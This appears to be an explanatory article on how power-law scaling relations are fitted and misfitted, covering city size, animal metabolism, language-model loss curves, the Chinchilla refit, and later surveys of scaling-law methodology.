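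Shalizi also offered a different explanation for the trend, based on each city's mix of industries. In the 133 areas with complete data, controlling for the output shares of four specialist sectors, including finance and management, reduced the exponent for size to −0.003, with a standard error of 0.028. Proponents of urban scaling argue in *The hypothesis of urban scaling* (2013) that such an adjustment is redundant because the mix of industries is itself tied to size: larger cities have more diverse industries, including higher-value services that smaller places lack. Shalizi finds it implausible that a larger population would by itself change a city's industries. A better-fitting curve would not resolve this disagreement about causes.

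### Metabolism and body mass

Biologists have long held that an animal's resting metabolic rate grows as body mass to the power 3/4. A simple argument gives 2/3 instead, because a resting animal loses heat mainly through its surface, and the surface area of a body of fixed shape grows as its volume to the power 2/3. Dodds, Rothman and Weitz (2001), in *Re-examination of the "3/4-law" of Metabolism*, tested both exponents on the data sets used to support the 3/4 law.

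Max Kleiber's 1932 study of 13 mammal species weighing from 0.15 to 679 kg did much to establish the 3/4 law. Over that range, changing the exponent from 2/3 to 3/4 changes the predicted ratio between the largest and smallest animal's metabolism by only a factor of two. Dodds and colleagues tested two much larger collections, Heusner's with 391 mammals and Bennett and Harvey's with 398 birds, and rejected an exponent if its p-value was below 0.01.

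| Animals | Species | Exponent | 2/3 rejected? | 3/4 rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kleiber, under 10 kg | 5 | 0.667 | No | No |
| Kleiber, over 10 kg | 8 | 0.754 | Yes | No |
| Kleiber, all | 13 | 0.738 | Yes | No |
| Heusner, under 10 kg | 357 | 0.668 | No | Yes |
| Heusner, over 10 kg | 34 | 0.877 | Yes | Yes |
| Heusner, all | 391 | 0.710 | Yes | Yes |
| Birds, all | 398 | 0.664 | No | Yes |

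The exponent therefore depends on how many large mammals are in the sample. An intermediate value such as 0.71 describes neither the small mammals nor the large ones well. The data do not exclude an exponent of 2/3 for birds or for mammals under 10 kg.

For mammals of all sizes, the answer depends on the test. The table compares fitted slopes. In a second test, Dodds and colleagues assumed an exponent, calculated how far each species lay from the resulting line, and used rank order to check whether those deviations still rose or fell with mass. That test rejected 3/4 but not 2/3, even with all 391 species included. The results probably differ because least squares gives great influence to points at the far end of the line, whereas a test based on ranks gives the 34 large species little more weight than any others. Dodds and colleagues found no compelling evidence for any single exponent,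 and they do not propose replacing the 3/4 law with a 2/3 law.

Some of the older evidence was also less independent than it looked. Of the 67 mammals in Samuel Brody's influential 1945 compilation, 32 had artificial values, most of them calculated from earlier empirical equations. In 1960, Axel Hemmingsen drew a line through data for 15 mammals without calculating the best fit. He used a slope of 0.73 because Kleiber and Brody had found that value.

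A sound theory could justify an exponent that the data can't determine. In 1997, West and two colleagues derived an exponent of 3/4 from the idea that evolution minimizes the energy needed to pump blood through a branching network. Dodds and colleagues found that the equations for pulsing blood flow were inconsistent and implied vessel walls of negative thickness. A reasonable correction to the equations gave an exponent of 6/7 instead of 3/4.

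### Irreducible loss and the exponent

Loss is an average per token, so AI scaling laws avoid the problem with city totals. They still share the problem of narrow range, because with the exponent of −0.050 that Kaplan and colleagues reported, a millionfold increase in computing power only halves the loss. However, training runs usually lie much closer to the fitted curve than cities do.

Cities and animals have no clear counterpart to the irreducible loss, the constant E in

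L = E + A·C^(−b),

where L is loss, C is computing power, and A and b are also constants. Only the part of the loss above E follows a power law. Take an invented model family with E = 1.5, A = 2 and b = 0.15. At 1, 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 units of computing power, the loss is 3.50, 2.50, 2.00 and 1.75. On log-log axes, the downward slope between neighbouring points is 0.073, then 0.048, then 0.029. The curve flattens steadily, and its slope is always below the true exponent of 0.15.

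A straight line on such a chart therefore underestimates b. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, measured the effect in six Pythia models, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Leaving out the constant changed the exponent by a factor of nearly two and made the mean squared error almost ten times larger.

Including the constant creates a different difficulty, because the data must then determine both E and b. If a researcher sets E too high, less of the loss remains to be explained by the power law, and that smaller part must fall faster to match the same points. A steeper exponent does this. If E is too low, a shallower exponent compensates. Here are two wrong curves for the invented family, chosen to agree with the true one between 1 and 100 units:

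| Computing power | True: 1.5 + 2·C^(−0.15) | E too low: 1.2 + 2.29·C^(−0.124) | E too high: 1.8 + 1.72·C^(−0.193) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| 10 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 2.90 |
| 100 | 2.50 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 2.09 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.75 | 1.61 | 1.92 |

Up to 100 units of computing power, both wrong curves stay within 0.6% of the true loss. Their forecasts differ much more, especially forecasts of the computing power required to reach a target. The true curve reaches a loss of 1.9 at about 46,000 units, the curve with the low constant at 14,000, and the one with the high constant at 2.5 million.

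*A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, a blog post, compares two published curves for language-model loss, after adjusting terms so that both depend on computing power alone. Kaplan's curve has no constant term, while the Chinchilla curve has a constant of 1.69. By the post's formulas, the curves differ by little more than 1% between 10^19 and 10^21 arithmetic operations, but at 10^27 operations Kaplan's gives a loss of 1.18 and Chinchilla's gives 1.77.

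Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched systematically for curves that fit the same data almost equally well. In one test, they generated ten artificial data points with 2% noise and found two fits whose fitting errors differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest computing budget in the data, the two fits gave estimates of the computing power needed for a given loss that differed by a factor of 75. The researchers had designed the data to be ambiguous, so the result shows that such a large difference is possible, not that it is typical.

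Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four real sets of training runs, including those for Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3. Among curves that fit at least as well as the one returned by the standard procedure, the disagreement ranged from 14-fold to 146-fold. Some of this disagreement reflects poor optimization, since the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. A better search would reduce the disagreement, but they could not calculate by how much at such small tolerances.

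Measurements near the irreducible loss help estimate it more than extra measurements in the range already covered. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calls the irreducible loss the hardest parameter to identify because doing so requires large models, plentiful data and long training all at once, the most expensive combination. *A Differential Theory of Quality-Resource Trade-offs for AI Model Selection* (2026) goes further and argues that a fitted irreducible error should not count as a measurement of the real one.

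The objection that other curves might fit as well has weaker support for language models than for cities. Barkeshli and colleagues compared the power law with an exponential curve that also levels off at a constant. The power law's mean squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller than the exponential's in fits across amounts of data, and 5 to 100 times smaller, with one exception, in fits across model sizes. But an exponential is an easy alternative to rule out. Mlodozeniec and Frei's fits went wrong on artificial data generated from a harder alternative, a power law with no constant and an exponent that changes partway along.

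### From success rates to a power law in attempts

A power-law relation can also arise from a power-law distribution. In 2024, researchers gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. The negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. This quantity is close to the failure rate when failures are rare.

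Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that a power law is odd for repeated attempts at a problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. Using data from the Pythia models, they confirmed this exponential pattern on each of 128 mathematics problems and found the power law only in the average across problems.

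Averaging produces it because the problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that success rates cover the range from 0 to 1 evenly. The average failure rate after k attempts is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1),

which is 1/10 after 9 attempts, 1/100 after 99 and 1/1,000 after 999. This approaches a power law with an exponent of −1, although no single problem follows one. A problem with a 50% success rate has only a 1 in 512 chance of surviving nine attempts. The easy problems drop out quickly, and the average increasingly reflects problems with success rates near zero.

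Schaeffer and colleagues proved more generally that failures fall as k^(−b) for large k if the density of success rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). They also proved the converse under mild conditions. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) also derives the power law from this behaviour near zero. A problem with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average, so if p has this density, the distribution of average attempts across problems has a power-law tail with exponent α = b + 1.

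The objections about tails therefore also apply here. The exponent depends on the hardest problems, and 128 problems contain few of them. Success rates below one in 10,000 are also hard to measure with 10,000 attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a Kumaraswamy distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, fit the success rates well. However, its density near zero is already a power law, so the good fit is weaker evidence for a power law than outperforming a log-normal would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that selection may explain part of the pattern, since benchmark designers deliberately include problems of varied difficulty and researchers are more interested in power-law results.

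Using the distribution of success rates can still improve estimates of the exponent b. On artificial data with a known exponent, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted the success rates first and derived b from them. The relative error was about a tenth of that from a least-squares line through the averages. Extrapolating to more attempts is riskier. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that n attempts per problem determine only the first n moments of the distribution (the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, where p is a problem's success rate). Many distributions share those moments but imply different success rates beyond n attempts, and testing more problems with n attempts each does not show which distribution is correct.

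## The Chinchilla scaling law refitted from its published figure

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power has to divide it between a larger language model and more training data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind estimated the best division, and their result became known as the Chinchilla scaling law. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the institute Epoch AI tried to reproduce part of that work. They recovered data for many of the training runs from a chart in the 2022 paper, fitted the same formula and got a different answer. One of the original researchers then confirmed that the original team's fitting program had stopped too early.

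### Three estimates of the best model size

Training a language model takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, there are about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameter. The same amount of compute can therefore train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many.

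Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the compute-optimal model size in three ways:

- The training-curve method follows the loss of each model during training and finds which size has the lowest loss at each of 1,500 computing budgets. A power law through these sizes had an exponent of 0.50.
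- The equal-compute method, also called IsoFLOP, uses nine fixed budgets. At each one, the researchers trained models of different sizes, plotted final loss against size, and fitted a parabola to the resulting valley. A power law through the lowest points had an exponent of 0.49.
- The formula method fits one equation for loss to all the runs and calculates the best size from it. This gave an exponent of 0.46.

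With an exponent of 0.50, model size and training data should grow at the same rate. The methods' estimates of the best model size differed more. For the compute budget of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, the estimates were 67, 63 and 40 billion parameters respectively.

The team then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, using about the same amount of compute as Gopher. Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, which was good evidence for training smaller models on more data. But Gopher had only about one token per parameter, so the comparison could not show whether 20 was better than 10 or 60.

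### From the formula to tokens per parameter

The formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the extra loss from limited model size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training. To find the best size for a budget C, replace D with C/(6N):

L = E + A·N^(−α) + B·(6/C)^β·N^β.

As N grows, the size term shrinks and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the derivative with respect to N is zero, which gives

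α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β.

At this point, making the model 1% larger lowers the size term by as much as the matching cut in tokens raises the data term. Solving for N and D gives

N_opt = G·(C/6)^a and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^b,

with a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). The best number of tokens per parameter is therefore

D_opt/N_opt = G^(−2)·(C/6)^((α − β)/(α + β)).

If α and β are equal, this ratio is the same at every budget. If α is larger, the ratio rises as budgets grow, and if β is larger, it falls. A small error in either exponent can therefore reverse the trend.

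### Recovering the runs from a chart

The chart showed each run as a dot, positioned by model size and computing power and coloured by loss. The PDF stored the dots as shapes with exact coordinates, not as pixels, so Besiroglu and colleagues could convert the chart to a text format and read the dots with a program. They used the axis labels to turn positions into model sizes and computing power, and the colour scale to turn colours into losses. The scale had only 256 colours, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01.

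This gave Besiroglu and colleagues 245 runs. They left five out of the main fit. Those five used fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and had unusually high losses, up to 70% above those of other models with similar budgets.

They then followed the original fitting procedure on the remaining 240. It minimizes the Huber loss, which grows with the square of a small error but only in proportion to a larger one, so outliers have less influence than in least squares. The switch comes at an error of about 0.1%. No formula gives the best values of the five constants directly, so the procedure runs an optimizer (a program that improves a guess step by step) from each of 4,500 starting guesses and keeps the best result. They estimated the standard errors by refitting the formula to 4,000 bootstrap samples.

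| Constant | Published, rounded | Published, unrounded | Refit (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 (124.58) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 (1293.23) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| a = β/(α + β) | 0.452 | 0.457 | 0.513 (0.02) |

The unrounded values come from comments that the original team left in the paper's source files. Only E and β differ significantly from the published values, and both are higher in the refit, as expected from the trade-off between irreducible loss and exponent. B changes fivefold, but its standard error is large and the higher β offsets most of the change.

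The change in β reverses the trend in tokens per parameter. With the unrounded published constants, the ratio grows as C to the power 0.087, or 22% for each tenfold increase in computing power. In the refit, the power is −0.025 and the ratio falls by 6%. Putting both sets of constants into the formula gives these recommendations:

| Computing budget (operations) | Tokens per parameter, published | Tokens per parameter, refit |
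|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 34 | 22 |
| 5.76 × 10^23 (Gopher) | 59 | 18 |
| 10^26 | 93 | 16 |

With a standard error of 0.018 for a, the 80% interval for the change in the ratio per tenfold increase runs from a 15% fall to a 5% rise, so the refit does not establish that the ratio falls. The published 22% rise is well outside that interval.

### Where the published fit failed

Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published curve fitted the data poorly. With the rounded constants, its errors were not centred on zero, and the refit was closer for 90% of the runs. On the 240 runs, the log-likelihood was 562 for the rounded constants, 838 for the unrounded ones and 880 for the refit. Rounding therefore accounts for 87% of the gap between the rounded constants and the refit. A refit has an advantage on the data it was fitted to, but adjusting five constants would by chance raise the log-likelihood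 by only about 2.5, far less than the remaining gap of 42.

The published formula also conflicted with the paper's other two methods. Besiroglu and colleagues put its recommendation at about 70 tokens per parameter, somewhat above the 59 calculated here for Gopher's budget, whereas the training-curve and equal-compute methods gave about 22. Hoffmann and colleagues had noticed that the formula favoured smaller models. They attributed this to the Huber loss, which gave less weight to low-budget runs that fitted poorly, and to slower growth in the best model size at large budgets. But the refit used the same form of equation and the same Huber loss, and it agreed with the other two methods, so the disagreement came mainly from how the equation was fitted rather than from its form.

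The intervals were the clearest sign of a mistake. The published 80% interval for a ran from 0.454 to 0.455, a width of 0.001. It did not even contain 0.457, the value that the paper's own unrounded constants imply. From 240 runs, Besiroglu and colleagues got a standard error of 0.018. An 80% interval extends 1.28 standard errors to each side, so its width is

2 × 1.28 × 0.018 ≈ 0.046.

They rounded this to 0.05, or 50 times the published width. A standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 50 times narrower needs 50² = 2,500 times as many runs:

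2,500 × 240 = 600,000.

The original team reported "over 400" models and probably had fewer than 500. The figure of 600,000 runs is approximate. Using 0.046 without rounding it up gives about 510,000, and if rounding of the published limits hid a true width of almost 0.002, about 130,000 would be enough. Even that is hundreds of times more than the team had. The resampling method cannot account for the gap either. Hoffmann and colleagues repeatedly sampled 80% of their data. If they sampled without replacement, the intervals would be about half as wide as they should be, but the published ones are about one-fiftieth as wide.

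### Early stopping and rounding

After the first version of the critique appeared in April 2024, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, explained on Twitter that the fit had gone wrong because the team averaged the Huber penalties over the runs instead of adding them up. Besiroglu and colleagues included this explanation in a revised version that May.

Averaging can change when the optimiser stops, although it does not change which constants fit best. The optimiser stops when the slope of the overall penalty, or the improvement from the last step, falls below a preset tolerance. With 400 runs, averaging divides every slope by 400, so the optimiser can meet the tolerance well before it reaches the best fit. The Huber loss makes this more likely, because beyond the changeover each run's penalty rises with a slope of only 0.001.

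The formula is also hard to fit. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) used noise-free artificial data to measure how sharply the fitting error curves as the constants change. Changing the exponents raised the error steeply, while changing A or B barely affected it. The curvature was 350 billion times greater in the steepest direction than in the flattest. An optimiser can therefore settle on the exponents and stop before it has found A and B.

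Early stopping also explains the narrow intervals. In each bootstrap round, the optimiser barely moved from its starting point, so the small spread in the estimates came from the optimiser's settings rather than the data. Stopping early on the reconstructed runs reproduced the published constants, which is good evidence that the reconstruction was accurate enough.

Rounding was a separate problem. Changing β from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by 13% at 100 billion tokens because D is so large. For a model with a billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, the unrounded published constants predict a loss of 2.635, the refit 2.633, and the rounded constants 2.695. That error of 0.06 is more than 20 times the ordinary variation between runs. Five models with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on different random samples of text, had losses with a standard deviation of 0.0026.

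Rounding affected the fit to existing data more than early stopping did, but early stopping distorted the recommended number of tokens per parameter more. Within the range of the experiments, the unrounded constants predict losses accurately, but at Gopher's compute budget they still call for about three times as many tokens per parameter as the refit.

In a summary of the work, Besiroglu and colleagues list earlier analyses that used the faulty constants: studies of the balance between training and running costs, a study of carbon emissions, a widely read blog post about running out of training data, and several of Epoch's own analyses. The formula method is popular because it predicts loss for any combination of model size and data, whereas the other two methods describe only the compute-optimal combination.

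### A dispute about the size axis

Derek Jones extracted the data from the original PDF again and compared his values with those of Besiroglu and colleagues in a blog post, Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). The values for computing power agreed to five decimal places, but the model sizes differed by about 10%. The size axis had no tick marks, so Besiroglu and colleagues had estimated positions from the text labels, while Jones used a dashed line that appeared to mark 40 billion parameters.

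Besiroglu replied that the line was really at 39.5 or 39.6 billion. Jones checked the neighbouring chart and found 39.554 billion, which is hard to distinguish from 40 billion by eye but different enough to produce the 10% difference. The post still includes a set of corrected positions that assume exactly 40 billion.

The coordinates in the post support the original extraction. Besiroglu and colleagues placed the labels for 100 billion and 10 billion 97.418 units apart, and the dashed line 39.241 units from the 100 billion label. On a logarithmic axis, this puts the line at 10^(11 − 39.241/97.418), or 39.554 billion, the same value Jones found on the other chart. The supposed error therefore appears to come from reading the line as 40 billion.

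Using Jones's sizes would have changed the fit little in any case. In one version of the fit, A rose from 514.0 to 548.5 and the exponents stayed the same to two decimal places. In the bootstrap version, no constant moved by more than about one standard error. Jones's correction stretches the logarithmic size axis by only 1.2%, so it should change α by about the same percentage.

### Refits since 2024

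The Chinchilla paper's parameter counts also did not match its descriptions of the models. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the size of each of the 50 listed models from design details such as its number of layers. All 50 results differed from the published counts, by 3.6% to 15.2%. Changing one multiplier in the standard formula from four to five reproduced 44 of the published counts.

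Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the law with all three sets of counts, using the critics' code. None of the five constants changed significantly, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. The ratio fell by 1.2 for each tenfold increase in computing power with the published counts, and by 0.6 with the standard formula. Counting differences of this size therefore matter little, but the refits do not independently confirm the law because they reuse the same reconstructed runs.

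Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the level of the tokens-per-parameter line but left it flat. Random errors mainly widened the intervals. Adding a fixed number of parameters to every model tilted the line, because this changes small models by a larger percentage than big ones. With additions or subtractions of up to 40 million parameters, about the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. If β is 0.37, the best tokens-per-parameter ratio halves with each tenfold increase in computing power at the lowest α and rises by about a third at the highest. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the Chinchilla results are robust, but this applies better to the ratio within the range of the data than to its trend beyond that range.

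Czech and colleagues looked for a more reliable way to fit the formula. They note that once α and β are fixed, ordinary least squares gives the best E, A and B directly. The optimiser then has to search over only two constants, and in their example the ratio between the steepest and flattest directions falls from 350 billion to about 11.

Mlodozeniec and Frei divide the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculate the lowest error that any fit in each box could have. They discard boxes that cannot improve on the best fit so far, split the others, and continue until the remaining possible improvement is negligible. This shows how close a fit is to the best possible one, which the standard procedure can't do. Using more starting points doesn't solve this, since on data from Meta's Llama 3 models, 32 starting points led to a better fit than 3,125 did.

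### Bias in the equal-compute method

The refit seemed more credible because it agreed with the equal-compute method, but that method has errors of its own. It fits a parabola, which is symmetrical around its lowest point, to loss against the logarithm of model size. The true curve is symmetrical only in special cases, and when α and β differ, the parabola's lowest point is slightly off.

Czech and colleagues tested this on noise-free data generated from the published Chinchilla formula. The method underestimated the best number of tokens by 0.3% when the model sizes at each budget ranged from half to twice the optimum, and the error grew to 5.1% when they ranged from one-sixteenth to 16 times the optimum. The error is the same at every budget, so it changes the level of the line but not its slope.

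A badly placed range of model sizes can do more harm. Researchers must guess the best size before the experiment, and if their guesses become less accurate as budgets grow, the fitted exponent changes too. Czech and colleagues saw signs of this drift in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek's models. Even with a symmetrical valley and perfectly placed sizes, the equal-compute method's exponent had about eight times the variance of the formula method's.

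On the Llama 3 data, the equal-compute method gave a token count about 60% higher than the formula method did. By the formula's estimate, using that many tokens would waste 6.5% of the largest model's training budget, or $1.4 million. On the reconstructed Chinchilla data, the estimated waste at Chinchilla's budget was 37.9%, which fell to 12.5% after the researchers removed badly placed runs and budgets without a clear minimum in loss. These percentages assume that the formula fitted to the unfiltered data is still correct far beyond the range of that data, so they are a more reliable measure of disagreement between the methods than of actual waste.

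### The advice of 20 tokens per parameter

The 2024 refit did not change the advice, which was based on the training-curve and equal-compute methods rather than the faulty constants. Once corrected, the formula agreed with those methods, giving 18 tokens per parameter for Gopher's compute budget.

Later fits make the agreement look less secure. While testing their software, Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to 217 of the reconstructed runs, all with budgets below 10^21 operations. They got values of a between 0.557 and 0.567, depending on the penalty used. Their constants imply about 14 to 16 tokens per parameter at 10^21 operations, but 6 to 8 at Gopher's budget.

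The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded may have a similar effect. When they repeated their fit with those runs included, they reported a best ratio of 25.6 tokens per parameter and a value of 0.512 for a. But the exponents they published for that fit, 0.345 and 0.452, give a value of 0.567 for a, and the full set of constants gives about 6 tokens per parameter at Gopher's budget. If those constants are right, including five runs with far too little training data can cut the recommended ratio to a third. Excluding them is reasonable, since nobody would choose to train a large model on so little data, but the extrapolation depends on that choice.

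Choosing a somewhat wrong ratio wastes little computing power, because the loss changes slowly near the best ratio. If the 2024 refit is correct, a developer with Gopher's budget who follows the published constants would use 59 tokens per parameter instead of 18. By the formula, a model with the best ratio could reach the same loss with about 11% less computing power. If instead the lowest of the later estimates is correct and the best ratio is 6, using 20 wastes about 13%. The rule of 20 is therefore still a sound guide to the lowest loss at about Chinchilla's scale, even though the data do not determine the best ratio precisely. The rule was never meant to minimize the total cost of a model with many users. For that purpose, a smaller model trained on more tokens is usually better because it is cheaper to run.

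The fit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives less precise guidance for larger compute budgets. At 10^26 operations or more, it is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

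## New training runs and surveys of published scaling laws

Refitting old results can reveal a badly fitted curve, but not whether the models were trained well. That question was behind the best-known disagreement about scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues reported an exponent of 0.73 for the best model size in 2020, while Hoffmann and colleagues found 0.5 in 2022. Kaplan's exponent was 0.88 before a correction for processing too many tokens at each training step. By 2022, developers had used Kaplan's law to choose the size of GPT-3 and several later models, which had too many parameters for their training data if Hoffmann's law was right.

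### Why the two exponents differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves a model's parameters. Developers usually raise it from zero during a short warmup and then gradually lower it. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so the rate hardly fell in their shorter runs. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that a schedule mismatched to the run's length raises the loss, but they did not show that it changes the exponent.

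Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation and others with over 900 training runs. They used 16 model sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, and two collections of web text, RefinedWeb and OpenWebText2. They began with a close copy of Kaplan's setup and corrected one feature at a time. The last column gives the best model size that each RefinedWeb fit implies for Chinchilla's computing budget.

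| Setup | Exponent, RefinedWeb | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Best size at Chinchilla's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 0.864 | 3 trillion |
| Last layer's computation counted | 0.706 | 0.699 | 787 billion |
| Warmup shortened | 0.602 | 0.603 | 292 billion |
| Decay matched to each run | 0.571 | 0.574 | 183 billion |
| Optimiser settings tuned, no decay | 0.497 | 0.518 | 77 billion |

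A language model's last layer calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of both model size and computing power, which understates the computation by roughly 10% for larger models and 90% for the smallest. This steepens the fitted line of best model size against computing power. Suppose the best size is 10 million parameters at 100 units of computing power and 1 billion at a million units, which gives a slope of 0.5 on logarithmic axes. Leaving out 90% of the small model's parameters and computation moves its point to 1 million parameters at 10 units and raises the slope to 0.6.

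Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. At small budgets, the best training run was often shorter than the warmup, so the learning rate was still rising when training should have ended. Small models needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, which made the best model size look too small at small budgets and seem to grow too fast as budgets increased. Porian and colleagues instead set each model's warmup to as many tokens as the model had parameters.

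The remaining correction was to the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the parameters during training. Kaplan's setup processed about half a million tokens per step. At that rate, a small model on a compute-optimal budget trains for only a few hundred steps, probably too few. For each model size, Porian and colleagues separately chose the number of tokens per step, the learning rate, and how much the optimiser smooths out noise between steps.

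Learning-rate decay had little effect. Matching it to each run lowered the exponent by only 0.03, and the final setup gave an exponent of about 0.5 with a constant learning rate, so Hoffmann's explanation cannot be the main cause.

The corrections were applied cumulatively, so the effect of each one could depend on the order. A further experiment suggests that the order mattered little for the optimiser settings. With tuned settings but Kaplan's original warmup and counting, the exponent was 0.717, close to Kaplan's adjusted value of 0.73. Tuning lowered the exponent by 0.12 when applied first and by 0.105 when applied after the counting and warmup corrections.

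The original charts would not have revealed the problem. On RefinedWeb, the line with an exponent of 0.835 had an R² of 0.999, slightly higher than the 0.997 for the corrected line. The chart of loss against computing power also looked normal. Poor training raised the loss of small models, but undercounting made them appear to use less computing power, and the two errors almost cancelled.

Pearce and Song identified the counting problem mainly from published information. They also trained five tiny models, with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. For the same runs, the exponent was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out those that represent the vocabulary. Leaving those parameters out is largely the same mistake that Porian and colleagues found in the last layer. Kaplan's models may have used the same table of numbers to read tokens and to score them, so leaving it out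 of the parameter count would also leave out the last layer's computation.

Pearce and Song attribute nearly the whole gap between 0.73 and 0.5 to counting, whereas Porian and colleagues needed both the counting and the warmup errors to reproduce 0.73. Pearce and Song's tiny models consist mostly of vocabulary parameters, which exaggerates the effect of leaving those parameters out. Porian's runs used about 1,000 times as much computing power and roughly matched Kaplan's budgets, so they better show how much each cause contributes.

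Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser settings only for runs with 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour that ratio and therefore Hoffmann's answer. They estimate from their tuning data that this effect is small. All the causes they found also weaken as models grow, so they most distort the small experiments on which researchers base their forecasts.

### What published studies leave out

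*(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) checked 51 papers on scaling for the training and counting details a researcher would need to repeat work like Porian's. Of the 51 papers, 45 gave a fitted law, but only 28 described how they fitted it, 19 shared their analysis code, and 17 shared scores or trained models. Fifteen did not explain how they counted parameters or computing power, the choice that moved Porian's exponent by 0.13 or more. Most papers that gave the number of data points had fewer than 50 per law. According to the survey's table, 25 papers validated their law in some way.

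Li and colleagues then fitted laws to three sets of runs while varying one choice at a time. The sets were the reconstructed Chinchilla data, Porian's runs, and their own models of 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Some choices made no visible difference, such as using the approximation C = 6ND instead of an exact count of operations. Others changed the recommendation:

- When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fits put the best ratio below 18 for budgets above 10^22 operations. When they kept only runs with at least 22, the best ratio came out above 22.
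- Using one learning rate for all model sizes gave very different laws depending on the rate. The best rate for their smallest models was four times the best rate for their largest.
- With the reconstructed Chinchilla data, a fit that started from the published constants ended almost where it began, although a search from 4,500 starting guesses found a lower error.
- Kaplan's formula consistently gave one token as the best amount of training data, which is absurd.

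Agreement with a famous result is poor evidence that a fit is sound. A researcher who expects 20 tokens per parameter could therefore try several defensible settings and stop at the one that gives 20. On the team's own models, a search with a single starting guess gave the law closest to Hoffmann's, and the most thorough search gave the law furthest from it.

In their survey's checklist, Li and colleagues ask researchers to report the formula and its assumptions, the training setup, how they collected the measurements, and how they fitted the curve. These details include the number and size range of the models, the method of counting parameters, the starting guesses for the fit, and any validation. Li and colleagues avoid strict rules because no known procedure guarantees a good fit. A complete report would let others find errors such as the one in Kaplan's warmup, but it would not prevent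 them.

A later study examines one item on the list, the range of data used. Many teams train every model with the same number of tokens per parameter. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026) show why such runs can't separate the effect of model size from that of data. Suppose both exponents in Hoffmann's formula, E + A/N^α + B/D^β, are 0.35 and every run uses 20 tokens per parameter. The runs then determine only the sum A + 0.35B. This sum is about 750 both for a law with A = 400, B = 1,000 and for one with A = 575, B = 500, so the two laws predict the same losses for these runs. But the best ratio for a given compute budget is 14 tokens per parameter under the first law and 0.7 under the second.

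Kricheli and colleagues screened 24 published designs for this problem. A design passed if the variance of the worst-determined combination of A and B was at most about 100 times that of the best-determined one. Eleven passed, including Chinchilla's. Most of the 13 failures missed the limit by less than a factor of four, so their fits leave the split between size and data uncertain but are not useless.

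They also trained about 1,900 models with 5 to 77 million parameters. One design used 12 fixed ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter, and the other was a grid of ten model sizes and 12 amounts of data. Curves fitted to the fixed-ratio runs matched their own data more closely, with an R² of 0.985 against 0.953 for the grid. Curves fitted to the grid predicted larger held-out runs better, with a typical error in loss of 0.156 against 0.237, and had the lower average error in 49 of 50 combinations of text collection, formula and training stage.

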